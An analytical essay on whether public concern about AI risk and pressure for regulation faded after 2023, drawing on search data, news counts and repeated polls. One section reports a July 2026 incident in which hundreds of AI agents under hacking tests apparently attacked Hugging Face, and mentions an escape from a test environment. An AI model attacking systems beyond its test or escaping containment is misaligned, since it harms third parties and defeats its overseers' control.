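# Did public pressure to regulate AI fade after 2023, and what makes concern about AI risk rise and fall?

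## The claim that pressure faded after 2023

Public debate about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) grew quickly after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Over the following year, scientists and company leaders warned of harms including human extinction, and governments in Washington, London and Brussels discussed rules for the companies that build AI. In 2024 and 2025, some commentators wrote that this alarm had passed. Some of them thought the chance of safety regulation, laws requiring developers to guard against serious harm from their systems, had passed too.

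News coverage, private worry and votes in a legislature do not have to rise and fall together, so the commentators may have been right about one and wrong about another. They often switched between them without saying so. Most of the polls and bills in the dispute are American, although Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety and the European Union wrote the most comprehensive law.

### The alarm of 2023

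The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free research preview and warned that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". On 14 March 2023 the company announced GPT-4, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 scored better than ChatGPT on tests such as the bar exam, as Capelouto (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*.

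Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on every AI laboratory to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. It also called for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, watermarks on synthetic content, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

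On 1 May the New York Times published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, about his departure from Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he had left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that he doubted anyone could keep "bad actors" from using it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety announced a one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers use the term existential risk for both human extinction and a permanent loss of human control. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. Hinton and Bengio signed, but no leader of Meta did. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, so some of the strongest warnings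 that spring came from people whose own companies would be subject to any new law.

The diplomatic high point of 2023 was the summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. The UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had reached a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and then discusses safety. A minister also told the UK Parliament about the launch of the first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests and researches AI models.

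### Who said the moment had passed

Claims that the AI safety movement had died began to appear in May 2024. The economist Tyler Cowen made the bluntest in a Bloomberg column, which The Irish Times reprinted as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). "May 2024 will be remembered as the month that the AI safety movement died," he wrote. He dated the movement's peak to the pause letter, which he said "got nowhere". Since then, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader of the US Senate, and his working group had issued a guidance document that promised federal support for AI research and stressed the American lead over China. The large developers had all released better products that spring. Stock markets were at new highs, which Cowen thought hard to reconcile with an approaching catastrophe. He added that the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, now expected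 AI to add very little to world output, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had done much to spread the idea of existential risk, had published a more optimistic book.

All of this concerns politicians, companies, investors and professors. Cowen gave no figure for public opinion. He also conceded that hundreds of AI bills were pending in the American states and called them the biggest obstacle to AI development, which seems at odds with the claim that pressure to regulate had faded. He noted that such a rush of state bills had typically ended in a single, milder federal framework.

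Cowen's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, made the narrower claim that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement, while safety work would go on. He wrote that he had drafted the post before the latest controversies at OpenAI and that his argument did not depend on them. The month the post appeared, the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned, and so did Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, who complained in public that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *AI #65*, an issue of his newsletter, that the timing of such a claim had rarely been worse.

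Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) treated Sutskever's exit as evidence that the "doomers" had lost. ("Doomer" is a mostly unfriendly label for people who think that AI may well end in catastrophe.) Axios argued that OpenAI had lost its last influential leader who questioned the rush to deploy, and that the industry's money was now largely in the hands of "accelerationists", who believe that AI's benefits are so large that slowing it down would be a crime. Axios also wrote that doom scenarios looked more far-fetched as the public got used to the limits and frustrations of real AI tools, but it cited no survey to support this claim about public opinion. It granted that the industry's critics still had "some footholds in Washington", but concluded that the companies had already chosen to develop first and ask questions later, while the government was still trying to pass its rules.

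Governments met again that month, in Seoul. Semafor reported that many countries and officials were missing, and the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker saw this as a sign that the movement toward a global agreement was "faltering". In August The Atlantic published an article headlined "AI Doomers Had Their Big Moment", and TechCrunch later titled its review of the year "Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement".

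Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and fierce critic of the safety movement, made the longest case that the pressure had faded. "AI panic reached a peak and then fell down," she wrote in *2024*, Techdirt's review of the year. Her evidence came mostly from lawmaking. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the EU's AI Act, had come to regret how broad it was. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of advanced models. A US House task force had advised Congress against placing undue burdens on developers where nobody could demonstrate a risk. The incoming Trump administration also seemed to her less inclined to listen to warnings of doom.

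By the summer of 2025, the panic about AI had subsided. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for The Atlantic, offered two reasons. First, the shock of ChatGPT wore off while chatbots were still recommending glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Second, technology executives, whose alarm had also served as marketing and lobbying, began to describe Chinese AI as a greater threat than rogue AI. Wong wrote only that the doomers' predictions "may have become less compelling" to the public, and he thought the doomers might be close to a resurgence.

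The mood has kept changing since. In December 2025, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post about its author's article for MIT Technology Review, described the same people as "on the back foot" again, partly because talk of an AI bubble had dominated the discussion. Nine months later, Lichtenberg (2026) tried to explain a surge of attention to their warnings in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, and his post drew more than 100 million views within days. Changes over a few months are therefore weak evidence of a long-run trend.

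### Six things that can fade separately

Some of the disagreement is about words. "The panic", "the movement" and "the moment" can each refer to any of the following.

- Attention is how much people search for, read about or report on a subject in a given period, whatever they think of it.
- Concern is how worried people say they are about AI when a survey asks them.
- Support for regulation is the share of people who favour a rule, or more rules, when a survey asks them.
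- Salience is how important people hold an issue to be compared with other issues, especially when they vote.
- Public pressure is opinion that politicians expect to cost or win them something, whether in votes, calls, protests or donations.
- Elite attention is the time and the public statements that lawmakers, officials, company leaders and prominent experts give to a subject.

In early 2026 a warning from inside an AI laboratory got less attention than a similar one had two years earlier, although politicians had more reason to worry about voters who were angry at the AI industry. Leike's resignation post of May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, by Lichtenberg's count. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", his post reached about one million in its first 48 hours. In February and March 2026, according to three polling organisations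 that Lichtenberg cites, American opinion on data centres shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects in the first quarter of that year. The comparison is rough, because the view counts cover different periods and people who fight a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills rather than extinction.

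### The waning thesis as an argument

None of these commentators laid out the whole argument in order. Assembled from what they wrote, and from what their conclusions require, the waning thesis runs like this:

1. Attention to AI risk fell after 2023.
2. Concern about AI and support for regulating it fell along with attention.
3. Pressure from the public was what had moved lawmakers to act on AI.
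4. So the prospects of safety regulation fell.

Counts of searches, news stories and broadcasts can test whether attention fell. The claim is wrong if those counts stayed near their 2023 level through 2024, and a claim of lasting decline is wrong if they dipped for some months and then rose above that level. A drop from the peak is weak evidence, because any series drops after its highest month. A return to the level before ChatGPT would be stronger evidence. A count of all AI news can also mislead, because it includes stories about product launches and share prices and can rise while coverage of the dangers falls.

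Testing whether concern and support fell requires yearly polls with the same question and comparable samples. If the shares of people expressing concern and support held steady or rose while attention dropped, the second premise is false. A single poll can't show whether opinion rose or fell. The Center for AI Safety claimed in May 2023 that its statement affirmed "growing public sentiment", but cited one survey, in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Axios had even less evidence a year later when it described a public that was losing its fear. Concern and support also need separate tests, since someone can worry less about AI than before and still want rules for it, or worry more and distrust the government that would write them.

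The claim that public pressure moved lawmakers is harder to check, because it is about causes. Evidence that lawmakers acted before voters asked them to, or in response to someone else, would refute it. Some such evidence exists. Lichtenberg writes that when Hinton left Google, there was "no meaningful public backlash to piggyback onto". The signatories of the extinction statement were mostly scientists, scholars and executives. Weiss-Blatt goes much further and describes the whole campaign as a top-down operation financed by a few billionaires, with advocates who went directly to Congress, the EU and the British House of Lords. Her account is a polemic, and a list of donations does not show whose vote or opinion the money changed. But if a small, well-funded group did move lawmakers in 2023, the waning thesis cannot be right that they lost interest because public concern fell. If public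 pressure moved them, there should be lawmakers who changed position after hearing from constituents, or who gained or lost votes over AI.

The third premise also doesn't follow from the second. A fall in concern lowers the pressure on politicians only if the concern was producing pressure, which depends on the issue's salience. Most people can tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity and then vote on prices or immigration. In that case, public worry could halve or double without changing the pressure on politicians.

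Cowen and Axios really rely on a different argument, which hardly involves the public. They say that elites put AI risk on the agenda and then changed their minds, so regulation stalled. This could be true even if polls showed high concern in every year from 2023 onward, so refuting the premise about public concern is not enough to refute the conclusion about regulation.

That conclusion is wrong if, after 2023, legislatures passed laws that bind the developers of frontier models and are at least as strong as what seemed achievable in 2023. The number of pending bills is weak evidence, since all of them may die in committee. A ban on fake nude images regulates AI, and so in a way does a limit on new data centres, but the signatories of the pause letter were asking for neither. Cowen himself saw interest in restrictions falling in Washington while it rose in the state capitals, so a conclusion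 about one level of government may not hold for the other. A columnist who wrote in May 2024 that the prospects for regulation had fallen could also have been right about that year and wrong about 2026.

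## Attention: how it is measured and which events moved it

The argument that public pressure to regulate AI faded begins with the claim that people searched for, read and reported less about AI risk after 2023. Researchers usually test such claims with Google Trends or counts of news articles. Both measures are cheap and go back many years, but both can show a rise or fall in attention that never happened.

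### How Google Trends works

Google Trends shows how popular a search term was relative to its peak, not how many people searched for it. For each week or month, Google divides the searches for the term by all searches in the same place and period. It then sets the highest point on the chart to 100 and expresses every other point as a percentage of that peak. A value of 50 means that the term's share of searches was half its peak, whether the number of searches was fifty or five million.

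When a user puts two terms on one chart, Google scales both to the higher peak. This table illustrates the effect with made-up numbers.

| Month (made-up data) | Term A, searches per million | Term A on its own chart | Term B, searches per million | Term A on a shared chart | Term B on a shared chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
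| 4 | 5 | 50 | 500 | 1 | 100 |

In month 2, searches for term A rose fivefold. They jump from 20 to 100 on the term's own chart but only from 0 to 2 on the shared chart. That rise is too small to notice, so a reader of the shared chart would conclude that the public never cared about term A. The shared chart also hides that searches for term A ended the period at two and a half times their starting level.

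The same problem can arise with a single term over time. Suppose searches for a phrase peak in 2023 and then reach ten times that height in 2026. The 2023 peak would appear as 100 on a chart ending in 2024, but as 10 on a chart that runs through 2026. Terms on separate charts aren't comparable either, because each reaches 100 at its own peak, even if one is searched a thousand times more often than the other.

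*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of how the public responds to advances in AI, separately rescales United States search data for 20 AI-related terms and then extracts the movement they share. The resulting index had a correlation of 0.57 with responses to a Pew Research Center survey question about whether people had heard a lot about AI. This is weak support for using searches to measure what people know about, because the comparison covered only three survey dates, and three points can easily produce a correlation of that size by chance.

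Search data also depend on the phrase chosen. Someone worried about AI may search for a company or a researcher who has just resigned, and a chart of searches for "AI extinction" includes neither.

### What a news count leaves out

The choice of outlets and search words can change the result of a news count. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 921,057 links to AI stories from 244 news sites in six countries, covering January 2022 to October 2024. They removed aggregators and press-release services by keeping only sites on a curated list of news outlets, which left 178,172 links. They could download only 31,252 of those, because the other pages had vanished or required payment or registration. The final sample, about one in thirty of the original links, therefore mostly represents news that people can read for free. If a large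 newspaper put up a paywall halfway through such a period, the count would drop even if its journalists wrote as much about AI as before.

Keyword searches can also return irrelevant articles. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, searched a newspaper database for the names of language models, including Google's PaLM, and got articles about palms. They fixed this by requiring the company's name in the same article. Their final set has 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023. About one in eight comes from PR Newswire or Business Wire, which distribute company press releases, and the count gives a company's chatbot announcement the same weight as an investigation into chatbots. Only 128 articles come from the New York Times, partly because the researchers' university had limited access to the big American dailies.

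Raw counts also rise when outlets publish more of everything or when a database adds new outlets, so a researcher should divide them by total output. Xian and colleagues used raw counts, as did Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. Ryazanov's team collected articles through Google Search and noted signs that it gives more weight to recent pages, which would make coverage in the early months of their sample look sparser than it was. They thought this bias too small to undermine the dataset.

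### Earlier rises and falls

The best long series comes from one newspaper, the New York Times. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mention AI or robots from more than three million articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and marked whether it was really about AI, how optimistic it was, and which hopes or fears it contained. Fast and Horvitz then divided the number of AI articles in each year by the total number of articles the paper published that year.

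Coverage fell from 1987, at the start of what researchers call an AI winter (a period of declining funding and interest), and reached its lowest point in 1995. It didn't rise sharply again until late 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of humans losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period.

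That last result is based on only 231 paragraphs in thirty years that mentioned loss of control, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers saw the fear in it. When they tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. But they found the same upward trend in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the rise was specific to one newspaper.

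AI coverage also went through a smaller cycle before ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research by Nguyen and Hekman that found coverage in major English-language outlets had declined since 2018 and suggested that 2018 was the peak of the hype. In 2021, these data could have supported the claim that interest in AI was over, but interest rose sharply within two years. Commentators declared the 2023 wave over after about twelve months, a short time compared with the eight-year decline that began in 1987.

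### The peak of 2023

The release of ChatGPT started the first wave of attention. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before the release with the six months after it, using 18 of the most visited free news sites in English (eight American, five British and five Indian). Coverage of AI rose tenfold, from a level that was already high by historical standards. Journalists also quoted experts and political leaders more often and linked AI more closely with danger. Much of this period came before the open letters, so people were already reading about AI when the letters were published.

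Xian and colleagues counted news stories by week. Stories about companies and their technology jumped in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, just after Google introduced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft relaunched its search engine Bing. Stories about regulation and security jumped in the week of 7 May, which Xian and colleagues suggest was prompted by a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May. But they infer this from the dates alone, and the New York Times interview with Geoffrey Hinton, published on 1 May, may also have contributed.

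The share of coverage devoted to regulation and security varied by country. The topic made up 16% of all the articles that Xian and colleagues collected, but 31% of the British ones and 35% of the Canadian ones. In the United States, business was the largest topic, at 21%. The regulation and security category also includes ordinary cybersecurity stories about phishing and data theft. Still, the case for regulating AI probably made up a larger share of the AI coverage that British readers saw in 2023 than of the coverage American readers saw.

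In Sweden, the debate about extinction was small. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three of the researchers sorted them by main argument. Thirty-one were about short-term risks such as biased systems, 11 were about long-term or existential risk, and 32 weren't about risk at all. The number of pieces grew quickly from January 2023, mostly because of pieces about short-term risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none. One mathematician was responsible for four of the 11, so one person with a strong opinion could move the Swedish trend. The data end a week before the Bletchley summit, so they can't show whether interest fell afterwards.

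Searches about existential risk from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023 and had fallen back by the end of the year. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a preprint led by the Seismic Foundation, tracks worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction risk. The Bletchley summit that November had little effect on them.

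Search interest in extinction had already faded when ministers gathered at Bletchley in November 2023 for governments' largest meeting on the subject. This timing fits poorly with the thesis that pressure to regulate waned after 2023. If lawmakers had simply followed public curiosity, they would have lost interest by the autumn. The drop in searches also came too early to be what changed between that meeting and May 2024, when Tyler Cowen declared the safety movement dead.

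### How quiet 2024 and 2025 were

Few published counts cover the supposed lull after 2023, and those that do are rough. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) covers the longest period, counting Wall Street Journal articles that contain at least one word for AI and at least one for risk. Their share of the newspaper's output was 0.31% in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, with an especially sharp increase after 2022. The share in 2025 was therefore still above its level before ChatGPT, but these two figures don't show whether it dipped in 2024 and then recovered.

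Shen's count also includes some articles that don't discuss harm from AI. Her list of 139 risk words includes general ones such as "fear" and "crisis", so an article about nervous investors in a chip company can be counted. She sorted the articles into 18 topics and read the 20 most typical articles in each. In four topics, no more than three of the 20 discussed a harm from AI, and she dropped those topics from the rest of her study.

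Shen then matched the remaining topics to a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. There were matches for jobs, energy use, misuse, security and misinformation. The category closest to the subject of the extinction statement, failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, got a weight of zero. The Journal did cover extinction at least once, since one of the headlines Shen quotes is about an AI pioneer who remains worried about it, but small themes get lost when a topic's typical words are compared with a written definition. Still, the result shows how coverage of AI risk could grow 25-fold without much of it being about losing control of AI.

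Another news study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), found a similar mix. Existential risk appeared in 6.7% of the North American articles on AI's harms and 9.0% of the European ones. Broader social harms appeared in about half of the articles in each region.

Companies paid more attention to AI risk in 2024, when commentators wrote that the moment had passed. According to *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), the share of company annual reports that mention AI risk rose from 9.8% to 30.4% that year and reached 41.2% in 2025. This is a different sort of attention from public concern. Annual reports lag behind events, and 2024 was the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT. A company may also mention a risk to protect itself from lawsuits, even if no one there is worried. But anyone who cites the business world as evidence that people had stopped thinking about AI risk has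 to explain these figures.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), an article critical of warnings that AI could cause human extinction, describes a "dramatic resurgence" of such warnings in 2025. It names *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The article gives no figures on how many people paid attention to these warnings.

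### The suicide stories

The largest spike in the Seismic Foundation's search data concerned suicide, not extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found three peaks in searches for "AI suicide", each following news coverage of a death that reporters linked to a chatbot: an anonymous man in Belgium in April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III from Florida in October 2024, and 16-year-old Adam Raine from California in August 2025. After the third, searches increased suddenly and by a large amount. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero for the whole period, rose at the same time.

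Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a teenager's death got people interested in regulation after years of warnings about extinction had failed to. They argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, so the chart suits their case. The rise in searches for regulation in August 2025 is probably real, because a spike in one term can't create a spike in another. It is much less certain that interest was flat before then, because they plotted "AI regulation" on the same chart as "AI suicide", and one huge spike can flatten everything else, as the made-up table shows. Interest in regulation could have doubled or tripled in May 2023 and still look flat on that chart. People interested in regulation may also have searched for "EU AI Act" or "SB 1047".

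Searches for "AI extinction" had a smaller peak in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues treat as a side effect of the suicide stories. But they date that peak to the middle of August and the suicide coverage to the end of the month, and they don't explain why someone who had read about a boy's death would search for extinction. They also describe interest in "AI extinction" as growing unevenly over the four years from a very low base, which is inconsistent with interest peaking in 2023 and then disappearing.

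They admit that search data are volatile and don't predict whether people will stay engaged. A parent who searches for a news story may also want to know what happened and have no view on regulation.

### What set off the wave of 2026

In July 2026, AI systems did damage outside a laboratory. A group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were being tested on their hacking skills. About 700 of them joined the attack, AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). The same month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development.

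Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views, far more than Jan Leike's post in May 2024 or Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026. Lichtenberg points out in Fortune that Coxon said little that more senior people hadn't already said, and offers several reasons why the message spread this time.

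Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him in public, which made his resignation harder to dismiss as a personal grievance. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working to make AI systems behave as intended, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Another safety researcher there called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

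Politicians from both American parties also reacted within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the independent senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg describes this as a shift in the Overton window, the range of opinions politicians can voice without damaging their careers. That description is fair, but it leaves the cause unclear. The senators may have helped the post spread, or they may have spoken up because it had already spread.

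Lichtenberg gives more weight to anger about data centres. Nobody was campaigning against them when Hinton left Google in 2023, and few people were when Leike left OpenAI. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres quickly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. A warning about the AI industry now reached many people who already disliked it. The timing fits quite well, since opinion turned against data centres in February and March, around or just after Sharma's resignation. But someone who objects to a higher electricity bill has no particular reason to share a post about superintelligence, and Lichtenberg has no data on whether the people angry about data centres were the ones who shared it.

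His last explanation is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often too. A cascade can start by accident, for example when an algorithm shows a post to the right accounts at the right hour. The claim may still be true, but if a cascade explains the size of Coxon's audience, that size is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma or Hinton. However, this explanation would fit any post that went viral, and nobody could have used it in August to predict which warning would be next.

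Lichtenberg says little about the break-in at Hugging Face, mentioning an escape from a test environment only as background to the employees' letter. The omission is odd, because the break-in seems to me the most obvious difference between the two waves. In 2023, people tried an impressive new product and then heard experts warn of possible future harm. By September 2026, they had read about teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots and about agents that attacked a real company. Coxon's warning came about eight weeks after that attack. The attack could have made the warning more believable, but the gap is long enough that something else could explain the difference.

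The size of the second wave is also uncertain. Shen's news count ends in December 2025, and the Seismic Foundation's search data end three months earlier. The remaining evidence is mostly view counts from one social network, where the same account can view a post several times. Lichtenberg at one point treats the 100 million views as 100 million accounts, which his numbers don't support.

### Did people just get used to the warnings?

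Habituation is a common explanation for the quiet period between the two waves. People respond less and less to a stimulus that keeps returning without consequences. Someone who read in May 2023 that AI might kill everyone, and then spent a year using a chatbot to write emails, would probably take less notice of the next warning.

If this is what happened, attention should have dropped soon after the first warnings, without any reassuring news to explain the drop. Later warnings of the same kind should have drawn smaller audiences, and a different kind of event should have brought attention back.

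The second half of 2023 fits the idea that attention falls as novelty wears off. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May and then fell, although nobody had shown that AI was safe, and the Bletchley summit in November barely moved them. It also fits that Sharma's post got fewer views than Leike's, though Leike's had much longer to accumulate them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, provides some further support. Predictions about what AI would do fell from 5.6% of posts in the early period to 1.7% in the late one, and discussions of how language models represent knowledge fell from 3.3% to 1.3%.

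Fear of catastrophe declined less clearly on the forum. Posts about societal collapse or existential threats went from 1.9% to 1.3%, but the study's estimate of the change is a factor of 0.91, which is hardly a decline. Posts about social impacts and risks in general stayed almost level, at 4.5% and 4.4%, and complaints about privacy more than tripled. These users seem to have got used to the technology more than to its dangers. The changes may instead reflect early enthusiasts leaving and people with other interests joining.

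The suicide stories are a problem for a simple version of the theory, because the third death resembled the first two but still brought a spike in searches. Coxon's post is a bigger problem. It was the same kind of warning as Leike's and Sharma's, from the same kind of person, so under that theory it should have drawn less attention than theirs.

Habituation could still explain the surge if the break-in at Hugging Face changed what a warning meant to people, as someone living beside a railway may start to hear the trains again after one derails. I find this plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because some event will always have come before a surge. Other explanations fit the same months. Ordinary news stories fade within weeks whether or not anyone has grown numb to them, and the disappointment with chatbots that Wong describes would produce the same drop in 2023 and 2024.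 A second break-in of the same kind and size would be a better test. If people habituate to incidents as they did to warnings, it should draw fewer searches than the first.

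## Concern and support for regulation in repeated polls

Searches about extinction from AI fell after May 2023, but people can keep worrying about something after they stop searching for it. The waning thesis holds only if concern and support for regulation fell too. Polls are the most direct evidence on both, though they are easy to misread. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, three in four voters in both American parties believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants*. In a survey that year by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 48% of Americans were concerned that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". In September 2026, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

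The 2026 figure for fear of extinction is 25 points higher than the Sentience Institute's from three years earlier, but the same as YouGov's. Neither comparison shows a trend, because many people think that AI could threaten humanity without thinking that it probably will, so the results depend on which of these a poll asks about.

### The questions that pollsters repeated

Few pollsters have asked comparable samples the same question for long. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed American and British polls in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States. They thought a German project and some official British surveys came closest.

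The most useful American series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, first asked Americans how much they worry about AI in an online poll on 14 April 2023 and has repeated the question since. The AI policy organisation Fathom runs a yearly survey, and Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) gives results from the survey's first two rounds. Fudzilla reported that the research organisation MITRE and the Harris Poll had twice asked whether today's AI is safe and secure. Dreksler's team also found questions about regulation and people's own jobs that had been asked more than once.

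| Source | What the figure measures | Country | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | US | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Jul–Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | US | 64% (Aug 2024), 71% (June 2026) |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry about AI "not at all" or "only a little bit" | US | 60% (Jul–Sep 2024), 56% (Feb–Apr 2025) |
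| Axios | Concerned about AI (Fathom's survey) | US | 30% (2024), 33% (2025) |
| Fudzilla | Think today's AI is safe and secure (MITRE and Harris) | US | 48% (Nov 2022), 39% (July 2023) |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Fairly or very worried about automation of their own type of work | US | 23% (2021), 31% (early 2025) |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Fairly or very worried about automation of their own type of work | UK | 18% (2019), 28% (early 2025) |
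| Dreksler and colleagues | Support AI regulation | US | 57% (2020), 66% (2022) |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Support AI regulation | UK | 66% (2020), 80% (2022) |

In Pew's main series, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months between December 2022, when ChatGPT was about two weeks old, and the summer of 2023. Later movements of one or two points are within sampling error. Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points either way, so the margin for a difference between two surveys of that size is about 2.5 points.

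By this measure, American concern didn't fall after 2023, but it didn't grow much either. The 2021 question was slightly different because Pew introduced it with a sentence about computer programs that learn human tasks. This hardly affects the conclusion, since the 2021 result was almost the same as the December 2022 result.

The total stayed flat because a large rise in concern among young adults offset a large fall among people aged 50 to 64. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* breaks the same answers down by age. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 56%, then 52%, then 47%. Three consecutive falls are unlikely to be chance, and they are the clearest sign of declining concern in any of these series. A columnist in his fifties who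 thought in 2025 that the people around him had become less concerned may have been right about them. But concern in this age group was still slightly higher in 2026 than in December 2022.

Other worries kept growing while Pew's main figure stayed flat. More Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, with the largest increase among adults under 30 (from 61% to 73%). Fathom's three-point rise is less convincing, because if its 2024 survey was about as large as the 2,036 interviews of 2025, a difference of that size is close to the limit of what chance would produce. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) also notes that positive feelings about AI had increased slightly. People can become more hopeful and more worried in the same year, and a question that makes them choose between the two would not show this.

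There is much less evidence on support for regulation than on concern. Dreksler's team give two figures from repeated polls, both ending in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Support had by then risen by nine points in the United States and 14 in Britain, so it was growing before the warnings of 2023. Most of the evidence since then comes from separate polls with different questions, so the claim that concern fell after 2023 is easier to reject than the claim that support for regulation did.

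### Rethink's measure of worry

Rethink Priorities asks people how much they worry in their daily lives about the impact AI might have on them and on society. They can answer "not at all", "only a little bit", "a fair amount", "a lot" or "nearly all the time". It asked Americans this question in April 2023, in June 2023 and again between July and September 2024, when it polled 4,890 adults.

To compare these rounds, Rethink calculated the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the 2024 survey is more worried than a randomly chosen person from an earlier one, with a tie usually counting as half. If worry had not changed, it would be 50%. Rethink estimated 58% for the comparison with April 2023 and 56% for the comparison with June.

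The 58% figure has the advantage of using all five answers, whereas a figure such as "41% worry at least a fair amount" changes only when people move into or out of that group. But 58% is not the share of Americans who had become more worried, and it doesn't mean that worry had grown by 8%. It also doesn't measure how worried anyone was.

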